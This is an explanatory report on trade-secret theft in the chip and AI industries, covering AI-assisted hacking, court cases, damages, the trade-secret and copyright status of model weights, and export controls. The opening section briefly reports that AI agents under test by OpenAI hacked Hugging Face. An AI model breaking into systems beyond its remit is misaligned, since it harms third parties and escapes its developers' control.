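AI can now do much of the work of hacking. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, although some of the passwords it reported obtaining did not work.

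In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model because of a leap in its hacking ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It distinguished between finding a software flaw and exploiting it, or turning it into a working attack. The review found that Mythos Preview was a real advance in exploitation, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but that it was unclear how much the model helped with finding flaws in practice.

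When attackers get better at exploiting software flaws, companies have less time to install a fix once a flaw becomes known. But better exploitation would probably have made little difference at NXP or Chimera's first Taiwanese victim, where the hackers logged in with passwords. Cheap labour matters more for intrusions like those than new attack techniques do.

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. Their methods were not new, but the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent. The agency thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This is only partly reassuring,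 because the same was probably true of many earlier intrusions, and automated attackers can try far more companies until they find a careless one.

AI developers may also have to worry about AI agents that nobody sent to steal anything. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* (2026) reports that in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

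These changes make RAND's grades of attacker harder to use, because AI reduces the people, time and money needed for at least some tasks. A lone OC2 hacker may now be able to do some of what used to require an OC3 group. The top grades have probably changed less, because they also depend on spies and physical operations. Defenders can use AI as well, and Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations so they could secure their software. But defences that a developer assessed against OC2 in 2024 may no longer stop an attacker with the same budget.

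## How much stolen secrets helped the recipients

A company that receives a stolen process recipe still has to make it work. The settings suit particular machines in a particular fab, and a different etching machine or another supplier's photoresist changes the result. Engineers have to run test wafers, find the defects, adjust the settings and try again. Each round is slow because a wafer can spend two or three months in the fab. Small losses at each step also compound. If each of 600 steps left 99.9 per cent of the chips intact, only about 55 per cent would survive all of them, compared with 94 per cent if each step left 99.99 per cent intact.

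Experienced engineers shorten this work, but the CXMT trials suggest they could not replace the document. In August 2016 CXMT first tried to make 18-nanometre DRAM from what its engineers collectively remembered, according to prosecutors cited in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM*. *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고* (이, 2026) reports that the original plan had 536 steps and grew to 615 after CXMT hired a specialist in ion implantation. Prosecutors treat the increase as a sign that Samsung's technology had leaked. If they are right, the 79 extra steps roughly measure what a team of Samsung veterans could not remember, although the specialist may have added some of them from experience.

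Jeon, a former Samsung employee and one of CXMT's first recruits, has given conflicting answers about whether engineers could rebuild the recipe from memory. At his first trial he said they could, which made the recipe sound more like ordinary skill than a secret. On appeal he said this was impossible, an answer he stood to gain from. In October 2026 the Seoul High Court cut his sentence from seven years to five, partly because he was helping to establish the facts in other CXMT cases.

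### SMIC after the settlement

In 2003, TSMC sued SMIC, a Shanghai foundry founded in 2000. SMIC settled two years later for $175 million, but TSMC sued again in 2006, claiming that SMIC had broken the agreement. A California court found a "significant probability" that SMIC still had TSMC's information and was using it in processes of 0.13 micrometres and below, according to a summary by TSMC (2007). A jury sided with TSMC on 4 November 2009. Six days later, TSMC (2009) announced a settlement of $200 million in cash. SMIC also gave TSMC shares and warrants, which brought the total to about $290 million, according to *Chip Makers Reach Another Court Settlement*, published on the website of China's patent office (CNIPA).

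TSMC's information probably helped SMIC get started, but SMIC did not catch up. It began making 28-nanometre chips in 2015, four years after TSMC, and 14-nanometre chips in late 2019, about four years after TSMC's comparable process. Analysts found 7-nanometre chips from SMIC in 2022, four years after TSMC began mass-producing its own.

SMIC had plenty of other help in those years. It licensed a 45-nanometre process from IBM in 2007, bought foreign machines, received state investment and hired Liang Mong-song two years before its 14-nanometre process entered production. This help probably explains most of its later progress. But engineers develop each process from the previous one, and nobody outside SMIC can say how much of TSMC's know-how remained in later ones.

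### Fujian Jinhua and Chengdu Gaozhen

Jinhua had state money, a new plant costing more than $5 billion and a process that UMC had developed partly with Micron's files. In late October 2018, as Jinhua was preparing to start production, the US government barred American companies from supplying it without a licence. American equipment makers withdrew the engineers who were installing and tuning machines at the plant, and UMC stopped the joint work. Production stalled in early 2019. Jinhua later resumed production on a small scale, and in 2024 the trade press reported that it was selling DDR4, an older type of memory.

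Jinhua therefore gained very little in its first years, even though many of the machines were already in the building. This shows how much a fab depends on its suppliers' engineers and spare parts. Micron's secrets may still have been useful, but Jinhua never got a proper chance to use them.

A former executive of Samsung and SK Hynix founded Chengdu Gaozhen in 2020 with money from the city of Chengdu. The company built a fab in 2021 and produced its first working test chips in April 2022. Police in Seoul said that reaching this stage normally takes four or five years and credited the speed to Samsung's 20-nanometre-class DRAM technology. But the company had also hired many Korean engineers, and the police counted everything those engineers contributed as a benefit of the theft. Chengdu Gaozhen was still trying to raise its yields when the investigation disrupted its work, so it never showed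 that it could mass-produce chips.

Money and foreign executives are not enough by themselves either. TrendForce describes Woodson, a Shanghai start-up with a registered capital of 10 billion yuan that recruited former executives from Samsung and TSMC. It filed for bankruptcy in June 2024. (Registered capital is what the owners promise to pay in, so Woodson may have had much less to spend.)

### CXMT's rise

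CXMT is the best evidence that a recipient of stolen secrets can succeed. Its share of the DRAM market rose from 1 per cent in 2022 to 7.6 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, according to *China’s CXMT Stole Samsung’s Semiconductor Technology* (Son, Lee and Kim, 2026). But CXMT also had almost every other advantage, so it is hard to tell how much the stolen secrets contributed.

Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, trace CXMT's technology mainly to Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009. In *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, they report that CXMT licensed many Qimonda patents and once claimed to have 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda documents. CXMT also hired Karl-Heinz Kuesters, a Qimonda veteran who could tell which of the old design choices were worth keeping. The city of Hefei paid 14.4 billion of the 18 billion yuan for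 the project's first phase and gathered suppliers around the fab.

Prosecutors say the theft helped CXMT far more. Diep Anh reports that a comparison of CXMT's materials with Samsung's found a 98.2 per cent match, but the figure means little without knowing which materials were compared and how. Jeon admitted on appeal that the process CXMT used was Samsung's, according to 채 (2026), in *100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다*. He had also testified that the young company lacked basic laboratories and never planned to do its own research, TechSpot reports. But his testimony about the technology is of limited value, because he insists that he knew nothing about 18-nanometre processes.

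The two accounts are partly compatible. Qimonda's cell design came from the 46-nanometre generation, and CXMT had to shrink it to 18 nanometres. Samsung's recipe would have supplied much of what it needed to do that. Samsung and the other two leading DRAM makers now use the same basic cell architecture as Qimonda's, so CXMT could plausibly have combined Qimonda's design with Samsung's recipe. The published evidence does not show how much CXMT's own engineers contributed to the combination.

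Even with all this help, CXMT needed years. Its alleged plan, "Project Hefei", was to obtain the recipe by September 2016 and make 10,000 wafers a month by August 2018. In late 2019 AnandTech reported an output of about 20,000 wafers a month on a 19-nanometre process, with commercial shipments due in early 2020. Prosecutors date CXMT's first mass production to 2023, but they may mean only its later 18-nanometre process. CXMT therefore took between three and seven years to put the recipe into production, depending on which process it was used for. During that time CXMT kept modifying and testing the technology to suit its own facilities, according to Asia Business Daily's *Prosecutors Indict Former Samsung Executive and Others for Leaking ‘K-Semiconductor’ Technology*.

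CXMT is weaker in newer products that a recipe from 2016 does not cover. One is HBM3E, a type of high-bandwidth memory, which stacks DRAM chips for use with AI processors. Only 20 to 30 per cent of CXMT's HBM3E works, compared with about 70 per cent of SK Hynix's, according to a Reuters report cited in *中 CXMT, 4F² 시제품 검증…'세계 최초 양산'은 미지수* (권, 2026). CXMT has also tested a prototype of a smaller memory cell that its rivals are still developing, which suggests that it now does serious research of its own.

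CXMT's recent profits owe a great deal to luck. At the end of 2025, after nearly a decade, the company still had accumulated losses of about 36.7 billion yuan. Then a worldwide memory shortage drove up prices. In the third quarter of 2026, according to *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026), CXMT had revenue of 118.7 billion yuan and a gross margin of 89.5 per cent, which implies a gross profit of about 106 billion yuan. If the theft brought CXMT into production a few years early, the greatest benefit may have been that its fabs were running when prices rose.

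### Putting a price on the theft

One can value a stolen secret by estimating what the recipient saved on research, what the victim lost in sales or profits, or what a willing buyer would have paid for a licence. The figures from the chip cases come from a mix of these methods, and some reflect only bargaining.

| Case | Figure | What it measures | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung and CXMT | 1.6 trillion won ($1.1 billion) | Samsung's development cost | Prosecutors |
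| Samsung and CXMT | 5 trillion won ($3.6 billion) | Samsung's lost sales in 2024 | Prosecutors |
| Samsung and CXMT | At least tens of trillions of won | Long-term damage | Prosecutors |
| Samsung and Chengdu Gaozhen | 4.3 trillion won ($3.2 billion) | "Economic value" of the technology | Police |
| Micron, UMC and Jinhua | Up to $8.75 billion | Value of the secrets | US prosecutors |
| Micron, UMC and Jinhua | $60 million | UMC's criminal fine | Plea agreement |
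| TSMC and SMIC | About $1 billion | Compensation sought | TSMC |
| TSMC and SMIC | $290 million | 2009 settlement | Agreement between the companies |
| ASML and XTAL | $845 million | Mainly research costs saved | Court judgment |

Research cost is the easiest measure of the benefit to document because the victim has the accounts. Samsung spent 1.6 trillion won developing the technology, but CXMT saved less than that because it still had to pay to adapt the process. CXMT's accumulated losses exceed 7 trillion won, more than four times Samsung's development cost. But research cost leaves out the value of the time CXMT saved, which may have been what it needed most.

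Estimating lost sales requires guessing what would have happened without the theft. Prosecutors derived their estimate of 5 trillion won in lost Samsung sales from changes in market share, according to Asia Business Daily. Financial News' *'Economic Spies' Undermining the Future* (2025) says it covers only one year's fall in DRAM exports. Either way, it looks too high. Wang and colleagues put CXMT's entire 2024 revenue at about $3.3 billion, less than the sales Samsung supposedly lost to it. The estimate could be right only if CXMT's arrival also pushed down prices, or if its customers would have paid Samsung considerably more. It would also have to assume that hardly any of those customers would have bought from SK Hynix or Micron instead. Samsung's lost profits would be smaller than its lost sales, because it would have had to pay to make the extra chips.

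Licence value is often hypothetical, since a market leader would be unlikely to license its newest process to a rival. Real prices can be low. In 2015 a patent company bought about 7,000 of Qimonda's patents and applications for roughly 30 million euros. But Qimonda was defunct and patents are public, so Samsung's secret recipe would presumably have cost far more.

The recipient's payment to the thief is an even worse guide to how much the secrets helped. CXMT paid Jeon 2.9 billion won (just under $2 million) over six years, according to PC Gamer. That is less than 0.2 per cent of Samsung's development cost.

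Incentives also affect the figures. Prosecutors seeking a long sentence tend to choose a high estimate, and a settlement depends on how badly each side wants to avoid further litigation. Criminal courts can often avoid the question of how much the secrets helped. In an April 2026 retrial, the Seoul High Court told Kim, a former Samsung manager, that such crimes waste the "massive time and money" invested in DRAM. It sent him to prison and fined him 200 million won ($145,000), according to Miami Herald's *Ex-Samsung manager gets 6 years, 4 months in chip leak case*.

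### What it takes to run stolen weights

Stolen weights are useful immediately, unlike a stolen chip recipe, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue. A copied model works as well as the original from the first day, whereas a chipmaker with a stolen recipe still has to improve its yield.

Running a single copy also takes little hardware. A model's weights normally have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs has about 1.4 terabytes of GPU memory, so two servers could hold a two-terabyte model and leave room for its working data. If the weights are stored at 16 bits per number, reducing them to four bits shrinks the file to half a terabyte, which fits on one server. Such a server costs several hundred thousand dollars, which is within the $1 million budget RAND assigns to an OC3 attacker, and cloud companies rent them by the hour.

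Besides the architecture, the thief needs software that divides the model among the chips. Free software does this for many published architectures, but writing it for an unusual architecture might take good engineers some weeks. About a week after Meta's LLaMA weights leaked in March 2023, a programmer released software that ran the smallest version on a laptop. But LLaMA was much smaller than a frontier model, and Meta had published its architecture.

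RAND's claim is weaker for thieves who want to use the model on a larger scale. A criminal group that wants help with hacking may need only a few copies of the model. A company that wants to serve millions of customers needs about as many chips as the developer it stole from, or more if its software is less efficient. A state that wants to run thousands of copies around the clock for research also needs many chips, which is especially a problem if it cannot freely buy the best ones. Like Jinhua, these recipients could have the secret and still lack the means to use it on the scale they wanted, although they could start small, which a chipmaker cannot do.

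### What it takes to use a stolen method

Using a stolen training method takes computing power, data and engineers, but a thief who lacks them could still sell the method to someone who has them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out. They cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example of how good methods can make up for scarce hardware. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on the computing for one model's final training run. But that figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, and analysts think the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. Most thieves could not afford that much, even though DeepSeek is the standard example of doing more with less.

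Techniques for improving a finished model, or for getting better answers from it, often need far fewer resources, and a small team can use them on a model whose weights are public. RAND's condition about computing power matters much less for these techniques.

Stolen AI methods should also help a recipient sooner than stolen chipmaking recipes. An AI developer can often test a new technique on a small model within days, whereas a chipmaker may wait months for a test wafer. Some techniques that work on small models fail on large ones, so the recipient may still need expensive trials on large models.

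Other leading developers therefore have the most to gain from a stolen method, because they already have the computers and the staff. Samsung similarly had working fabs and experienced engineers when it hired Liang, and it beat TSMC to FinFET chips about three and a half years later. CXMT started with neither and is still behind after ten years.

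## What the law achieved

Trade secret law is meant to punish theft, stop recipients from using the secrets, compensate owners and deter others. The chip cases did much better at punishment than at the other three aims. Ten years after CXMT allegedly obtained Samsung's recipe, South Korean judges were still deciding how long one of its engineers should spend in prison, and CXMT was by then a major memory maker.

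### What each law requires

Congress created two federal crimes in 1996. The ordinary one, theft of trade secrets, is section 1832 of the US criminal code. Prosecutors must prove that the information was a trade secret and that the defendant knowingly took, copied, received or kept it without permission. They must also prove that he intended someone other than the owner to profit, and that he intended or knew that the owner would be harmed. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) explains that no one needs to have actually profited or been harmed. Ding could therefore be guilty even if, as his lawyers said, he never used Google's files.

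The other crime, economic espionage (section 1831), has a maximum sentence of 15 years instead of ten. Prosecutors do not have to prove profit or harm, but they must prove that the defendant intended or knew that the crime would benefit a foreign government. The judge found this unproven and acquitted Ding on these counts. The Justice Department is appealing, ABC News reports. It can appeal because the jury had already convicted Ding, so an appeal court could restore the verdict without a second trial.

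Since 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act has also let trade secret owners sue in federal court, where they only have to show that their claim is more likely true than not. They can claim their own losses and the thief's gains, and a court can add up to twice that amount if the theft was wilful and malicious.

Under Taiwan's National Security Act, as amended in 2022, taking a listed core technology for China or another foreign power carries five to 12 years in prison. Taking it intending it to be used abroad carries three to 10 years, whether or not a government is involved. The second offence would have suited the evidence against Ding much better than the American offence did, since nobody doubted that he planned to build his business in China. A company is also liable for an employee's offence unless the company did its best to prevent it. According to Focus Taiwan, Tokyo Electron's subsidiary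 was the first company to face such a case.

South Korea's industrial technology law works in a similar way. Prosecutors used to have to prove that the defendant's purpose was to have the technology used abroad. Under amendments in force since July 2025, they need only prove that the defendant knew it would be. The amendments also raised the maximum fine for leaking a "national core technology" abroad from 1.5 billion to 6.5 billion won (about $4.6 million), and courts can now award owners up to five times their losses.

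In the Netherlands, an employee who discloses company secrets faces at most six months in prison, while someone who deliberately breaks sanctions faces up to six years. This probably helps explain why prosecutors charged the ASML engineer under sanctions law. Since May 2025, passing sensitive information, including business information, to a foreign government has been a separate offence with a maximum sentence of eight years.

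Governments can also act against a company without a trial. The US Commerce Department can bar American firms from supplying it, as it did with Jinhua. Under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, the president can sanction foreigners who knowingly engaged in or benefited from a significant theft that threatens US national security or the economy. The act defines "knowingly" to include people who should have known. This standard is far easier to meet than the criminal one, which requires a recipient to know that the secret was stolen.

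The act is narrower in other ways. It covers only thefts from Americans and American companies since 5 January 2023, so it could not have helped Samsung or TSMC, or Micron in the UMC case. It expires in January 2030 unless Congress renews it. It also does not let the president block imports of goods, so a sanctioned chipmaker could still sell its chips in the United States unless another law stopped it.

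### Results in court

The table covers the main cases that have led to a verdict, plea or court order. The last column gives the approximate time from the first known or alleged theft to the judgment.

| Defendant | Charge or claim | Result | Penalty or remedy | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel engineer who joined AMD | Wire fraud (US) | Pleaded guilty | 3 years in prison | 4 |
| Intel engineer who joined Microsoft | Trade secret theft (US) | Pleaded guilty | Probation and a fine | 5 |
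| Ding | Trade secret theft and economic espionage (US) | Guilty of theft only; appeals pending | One year less a day | 4 |
| Chen Li-ming | National security offences (Taiwan) | Guilty | 10 years | Under 3 |
| Tokyo Electron Taiwan | Failure to prevent the offence (Taiwan) | Guilty | NT$150 million fine, suspended | Under 3 |
| SK Hynix employee | Leaking technology (South Korea) | Guilty | 18 months | 4 |
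| Jeon, formerly of Samsung | Leaking technology (South Korea) | Guilty | 5 years, cut from 7 | 10 |
| ASML engineer | Breaking sanctions (Netherlands) | Guilty | 3 years | 1, from arrest |
| UMC | Trade secret theft (US) | Pleaded guilty | $60 million fine | 5 |
| UMC | Trade secret theft (Taiwan) | Guilty | NT$20 million fine, cut from NT$100 million | 6 |
| Fujian Jinhua | Economic espionage (US) | Acquitted | None | 8 |
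| Two Lapsus$ teenagers | Hacking (UK) | Jury found they did it | Secure hospital; youth rehabilitation order | Under 2 |
| Liang | Civil claim by TSMC (Taiwan) | TSMC won | Barred from Samsung until the end of 2015 | 5 |
| SMIC | Civil claim by TSMC (US) | Jury sided with TSMC; settled | About $290 million | At least 6 |
| XTAL | Civil claim by ASML (US) | ASML won | $845 million, uncollected; ASML got XTAL's intellectual property | 4 |

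Eleven of the 15 cases took four years or more. A process recipe may still be valuable after that long, but most algorithmic secrets would not be, and a model that was at the frontier when someone stole it would be several generations old.

### Punishing the thief

Courts punished most of the thieves who could be brought before them, but the sentences had little to do with the secrets' value. Ding faced a theoretical maximum of 70 years on the theft counts and received less than one year, about a quarter of Gong's sentence for taking missile-sensor files.

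Part of the problem is that American sentencing guidelines depend heavily on financial loss, which is very hard to estimate for a trade secret. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* predicted that Ding's sentence would depend on the value of what he took and whether he intended to use it commercially. Cooperation and settlements also shortened sentences, including those of Jeon, TSMC's Ko Yi-ping and UMC's engineers.

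Companies received light penalties compared with what the statutes allow. Section 1832, as published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, lets a court fine an organisation up to three times what the stolen secret is worth to it, including the research costs it avoided. If Micron's secrets had been worth the $8.75 billion that prosecutors suggested, the maximum fine would have been about $26 billion, but UMC paid $60 million. The $8.75 billion estimate was probably far too high, and UMC was also rewarded for helping prosecutors against Jinhua. Jinhua has since been acquitted, which makes that deal look worse.

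### Stopping the recipient and paying the owner

The law rarely stopped a recipient in time. Taiwan's courts barred Liang from working for Samsung only after he had worked there for almost three years. South Korean prosecutors charged engineers who had worked for CXMT, but CXMT kept making memory. ASML did shut down XTAL, but only in the United States.

The clearest success, against Jinhua, did not involve the courts. The Commerce Department cut Jinhua off from American suppliers within days of deciding to, more than five years before the trial ended. It argued that Jinhua's production could drive American makers of memory for military systems out of business. It did not have to prove theft, and Jinhua's later acquittal did not end the restriction. Such a restriction is effective, but it also lets a government cripple a company that a court later finds not guilty.

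The Defend Trade Secrets Act offers a fast remedy. In extraordinary circumstances, a judge can order the seizure of stolen material without first warning the person who has it. According to WIPO's text, the owner must show that an ordinary court order would not work, that the defendant actually has the material, and that he would hide or destroy it if warned. Federal officers then take the material into the court's custody, where any storage device stays off the internet, and the judge holds a hearing within seven days. This could work well against an employee whose only copy of a model is on a hard drive at home, but it is useless once he has sent a copy abroad.

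Owners got substantial compensation mainly from companies that could pay and had a reason to. SMIC wanted to sell chips to American customers, UMC wanted to end its dispute with Micron, and Tokyo Electron wanted to keep selling machines to TSMC. XTAL went bankrupt instead. Individual thieves can almost never pay for the loss they cause. Ding owes nearly $190,000 in restitution, which is less than one senior AI engineer's annual salary.

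### Evidence on deterrence

No published study appears to measure whether prosecutions or longer sentences reduce trade secret theft. The effect would be very hard to measure because nobody knows how many thefts go undetected. If prosecutions rise after a new law, the cause could be more theft, better detection or prosecutors more willing to bring cases.

The closest research is on related questions. In *Law and Innovation*, Ivan Png (2017) found that large companies and those in high-technology industries spent more on research after American states strengthened their civil trade secret laws. This suggests that owners felt safer or found secrecy more worthwhile, but it is weak evidence of what thieves did. In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, Daniel Nagin (2013) reviewed the evidence on crime generally and concluded that the chance of getting caught deters people much more than the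 length of the sentence.

Nagin's conclusion may not fully apply to engineers, since a well-paid engineer has more to lose from any conviction than a typical burglar. But if it roughly holds, the chip cases are discouraging, because an engineer tempted to copy files would be right to think he will probably get away with it. Google missed Ding's uploads for a year and a half, and hackers hardly ever stand trial.

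### Why courts rarely reach people abroad

US trade secret law can apply to conduct abroad. According to the Congressional Research Service, both crimes can cover such conduct if the offender is American or if someone commits part of the offence in the United States. Civil claims can also extend abroad. In 2024 an appeal court upheld more than $400 million in damages and penalties against Hytera, a Chinese radio maker that had hired Motorola engineers in Malaysia and used Motorola's code. Some of the sales took place outside the United States, but the court found that the law covered them because Hytera had promoted its radios at American trade shows.

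Bringing the defendant to court is harder. China does not extradite its citizens, and the United States has no extradition treaty with either China or Taiwan. Criminal cases therefore depend on arresting people before they leave. In May 2026 Belgian police arrested a former researcher at the chipmaker BelGaN as he tried to board a flight to China at a Brussels airport, according to Tom's Hardware's *Belgian-Chinese semiconductor researcher arrested over alleged GaN trade-secret theft*. Investigators suspect that he ran a Chinese company using the same technology while he worked for BelGaN. They began investigating BelGaN only because it had gone bankrupt in 2024. He has been charged but not tried.

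Recipients are harder to reach than thieves because they may never have to travel. In the Arizona case, The Jerusalem Post reports that Guy Galanti secretly sent photographs of his employer's wafer-testing design to someone who ran a competing company in Taiwan. Police arrested Galanti, who spent nine months in custody. The Justice Department did not publicly name the recipient.

Even when a recipient appears in court, prosecutors have to prove that it knew the secret was stolen. The evidence is usually in the recipient's offices, and a foreign government may refuse to help collect it, especially one that owns the recipient. An owner who wins damages also has difficulty collecting them, since Chinese courts seldom enforce American judgments. Hackers abroad are at least as hard to reach, because investigators first have to identify them.

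Sanctions and import bans avoid some of these problems because they target the recipient's business instead of its staff. Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* makes this case for the 2022 act, noting that lawsuits and prosecutions often fall short when the beneficiaries are overseas. The act requires the president to choose at least five penalties from a list. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), the official notice from the Treasury's sanctions office, lists exactly five for MiraclePlus's funds, including bans on dollar payments through American banks and on significant American investment. These penalties hurt a fund that may want American investors, but they might barely affect a chipmaker with state money and customers in China.

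American trade law can fill the gap that the sanctions act leaves for goods. The US International Trade Commission, a federal agency, can bar imports made with stolen trade secrets, and a 2011 appeals court ruling allows this even if the theft happened entirely abroad. The commission can do this without arresting anyone or collecting any money, but only when a product crosses the border.

### The case for harsher penalties

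Supporters of longer sentences reasonably argue that they can deter engineers who live where they can be arrested. Someone offered the kind of money that CXMT paid Jeon might risk 18 months in prison, but perhaps not ten years. Long sentences also help prosecutors bargain for cooperation. Jeon and Ko both had a reason to cooperate because they had a lot to lose, and people who know how the recipient of the secrets worked are often the best source of evidence against it.

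In South Korea, many defendants avoided prison. The Federation of Korean Industries, a business lobby that wanted tougher sentencing, counted 33 first-instance decisions under the industrial technology law in 2021. Nearly 88 per cent ended in acquittal or a suspended sentence. Well over half were acquittals, which a higher maximum sentence would not prevent. Changing what prosecutors must prove, as South Korea did in 2025, seems more likely to help.

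The main argument against harsher penalties is that they fall on the people who are easiest to catch. Doubling the maximum sentence would not affect CXMT's owners, Chimera's hackers or whoever received Galanti's photographs. A thief who expects ten years in prison also has a stronger reason to leave the country early, which makes him harder to arrest. Severe laws with vague boundaries can also frighten people who have done nothing wrong. The US Justice Department's China Initiative (2018 to 2022) brought several weak cases against academics. Many scientists of Chinese origin said it made them feel unwelcome, and some presumably took their knowledge elsewhere.

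Tougher sanctions also risk retaliation. ABC News reports that Beijing promised "necessary measures" in response to the sanctions on Ding's company and investors, but did not say what those measures would be.

Longer prison sentences probably help somewhat where existing ones are very short, but they are a poor substitute for catching more thieves sooner, which employers can do more to bring about than legislatures can.

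### Model weights as trade secrets

Model weights can almost certainly be trade secrets in the United States. The legal definition covers all kinds of technical information, including programs and codes, however it is stored. A frontier model's weights are clearly valuable because competitors do not have them, so a dispute would probably depend on whether the developer took reasonable measures to protect them. Ding's case did not test whether weights qualify, because none of the charges involved them.

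In 2012 an appeal court overturned the conviction of Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer who had copied the code of Goldman Sachs' trading system. The criminal law then covered only products meant for sale, and the bank never intended to sell the system. That December, Congress extended the law to products and services that a company only uses itself, as the Congressional Research Service explains. Without that change, someone who stole a model that a developer kept for its own research might have had a good defence.

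The requirement to take reasonable measures is not very demanding. Courts look for steps such as confidentiality agreements, warnings to staff, locked rooms and limits on access. In one case the Congressional Research Service cites, the tyre maker Goodyear had fenced its factory, checked visitors and made them promise not to take photographs. The judges found this sufficient and said Goodyear did not have to keep its own staff and suppliers "in the dark" about machines they needed for their work. By the same reasoning, an AI developer can let a cloud provider host its weights under a confidentiality agreement without giving up protection.

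A developer that kept an access list, logged downloads and made everyone sign a confidentiality agreement would probably meet the legal standard for protecting trade secrets, but those measures would not stop a competent hacking group, let alone a state. Google met the standard even though, according to Ding's lawyers, its documents were very widely accessible within the company. A company's lawyers may therefore consider its security adequate when RAND would not.

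The same law covers algorithmic secrets, but it protects them less well in practice. An owner has to identify the secret, which is difficult when the secret is a few sentences that resemble published research. Independent discovery is also legal. Competing developers work on the same problems, so a rival that starts using the same technique may well have discovered it independently, and proving otherwise may be impossible.

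Reverse engineering is legal too. This makes it doubtful that trade secret law covers distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on answers from another developer's model. The rival may be breaking the developer's terms of service, but it has not taken the weights, and the developer gave it the answers voluntarily.

An employee who thinks the company is breaking the law can report it in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, and is immune from trade secret liability even if the report contains secrets. The immunity does not cover someone who posts the weights online to make a point.

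### Copyright, and what happens after a leak

Copyright would be useful to developers because it can bind people who never signed a contract, and it remains after a work becomes public. But American copyright protects only what a human author has created, and nobody chooses the individual numbers in a model.

Developers can reply that people choose the architecture, the training data and much else, and that copyright protects a program in machine code even though a compiler (software that translates programs) produced it. The comparison with a compiler seems weak, because machine code is a translation of something a programmer wrote and the weights have no human-written version. Copyright also excludes methods of operation, and weights are arguably little more than settings that make a program work. The code used to train and run a model, however, generally has copyright protection.

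In March 2023, after someone leaked its LLaMA weights, Meta sent copyright takedown notices. GitHub, which hosts software projects, removed a program for downloading the weights. Takedown notices are effective because websites usually comply before anyone has tested the claim in court, but Meta's did not get the weights off the internet.

A leak's effect on trade secret protection depends on who gets the file. If a spy agency steals a model and keeps it to itself, the weights are still secret from everyone else, and the developer keeps its rights against other people. If someone posts the file publicly and it spreads, those rights soon disappear, because competitors can easily find the weights and they are no longer secret. The person who leaked the file is still liable, and anyone who downloaded it early on and had reason to know where it came from may be liable too.

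A California appeal court reached a similar conclusion in 2004 about a short program for unscrambling DVDs. Hundreds of people had posted the program online, and the court would not order one of them to take it down because the program was probably no longer a secret. A multi-terabyte model would spread more slowly, so a developer that notices a leak within hours might still contain it. LLaMA spread within days, but its largest version was at most a few hundred gigabytes.

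A company that used a stolen model to sell an online service would also be outside the trade commission's reach. An appeals court ruled in 2015 that the commission's power to bar imports covers physical articles and not data sent over the internet. The sanctions act, by contrast, exempts imported goods but not services, so sanctions on the company could stop Americans from paying to use the model. Together, the two laws might cover both a chip made from a stolen recipe and a service that runs on stolen weights, but neither could do much about a company that sells only in its own country.

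### Export controls on weights

In the last days of the Biden administration, in January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule that for the first time controlled the export of model weights. It applied to models with unpublished weights that were trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, more than nearly any model then in use had required. Sending such weights abroad would require a licence, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and close allies. The weights control was part of a larger and more controversial rule that limited how many AI chips most countries could buy.

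The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would withdraw the whole rule, two days before companies would have had to comply with most of it. It said the rule would have held back American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries. Most of the opposition had been to the chip limits, so the administration may have dropped the weights control largely because it was part of the same rule.

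The US government appears not to have replaced it with another general rule on weights by late 2026. Export law can still apply to weights. The Commerce Department can require a licence for a particular export by writing to the company, and separate rules restrict dealings with sanctioned countries and blacklisted companies. But developers are less certain what they may send where, and prosecutors have no simple charge of exporting a frontier model without permission.

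Such an offence would have been useful mainly against insiders. It would not have stopped a foreign hacker, who is breaking the law anyway. But a prosecutor could have charged an employee who deliberately sent controlled weights to China, and would not have had to prove that the file was a trade secret, that the developer had protected it properly or that the employee wanted to help the Chinese state. The maximum sentence for a deliberate export offence is 20 years, twice the maximum for trade secret theft. Dutch prosecutors had much the same advantage in the case against the ASML engineer.

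## How chipmakers guard secrets and how thefts were found

Chipmakers publish little about how they protect their secrets, partly because a detailed description would help thieves. TSMC's *Information Security* lists ten areas of work, such as access control and supply chain security, and says that security executives report to a board committee every six months. Samsung's *Tech for All > Security* mentions encryption and a global system for monitoring suspicious activity. Most of the useful detail comes from court documents and news reports about thefts, so the best-known controls tend to be those that thieves bypassed.

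### Phones and cameras

The fullest description of TSMC's phone ban comes from 小丰子3C俱樂部, a Taiwanese technology blog that relied on its followers' accounts. Employees, contractors and visitors hand in their phones at the factory entrance and use special company phones inside, although some staff may now have smartphones. Samsung disables the cameras and audio recording on employees' phones in its labs and factories, according to SamMobile (2021).

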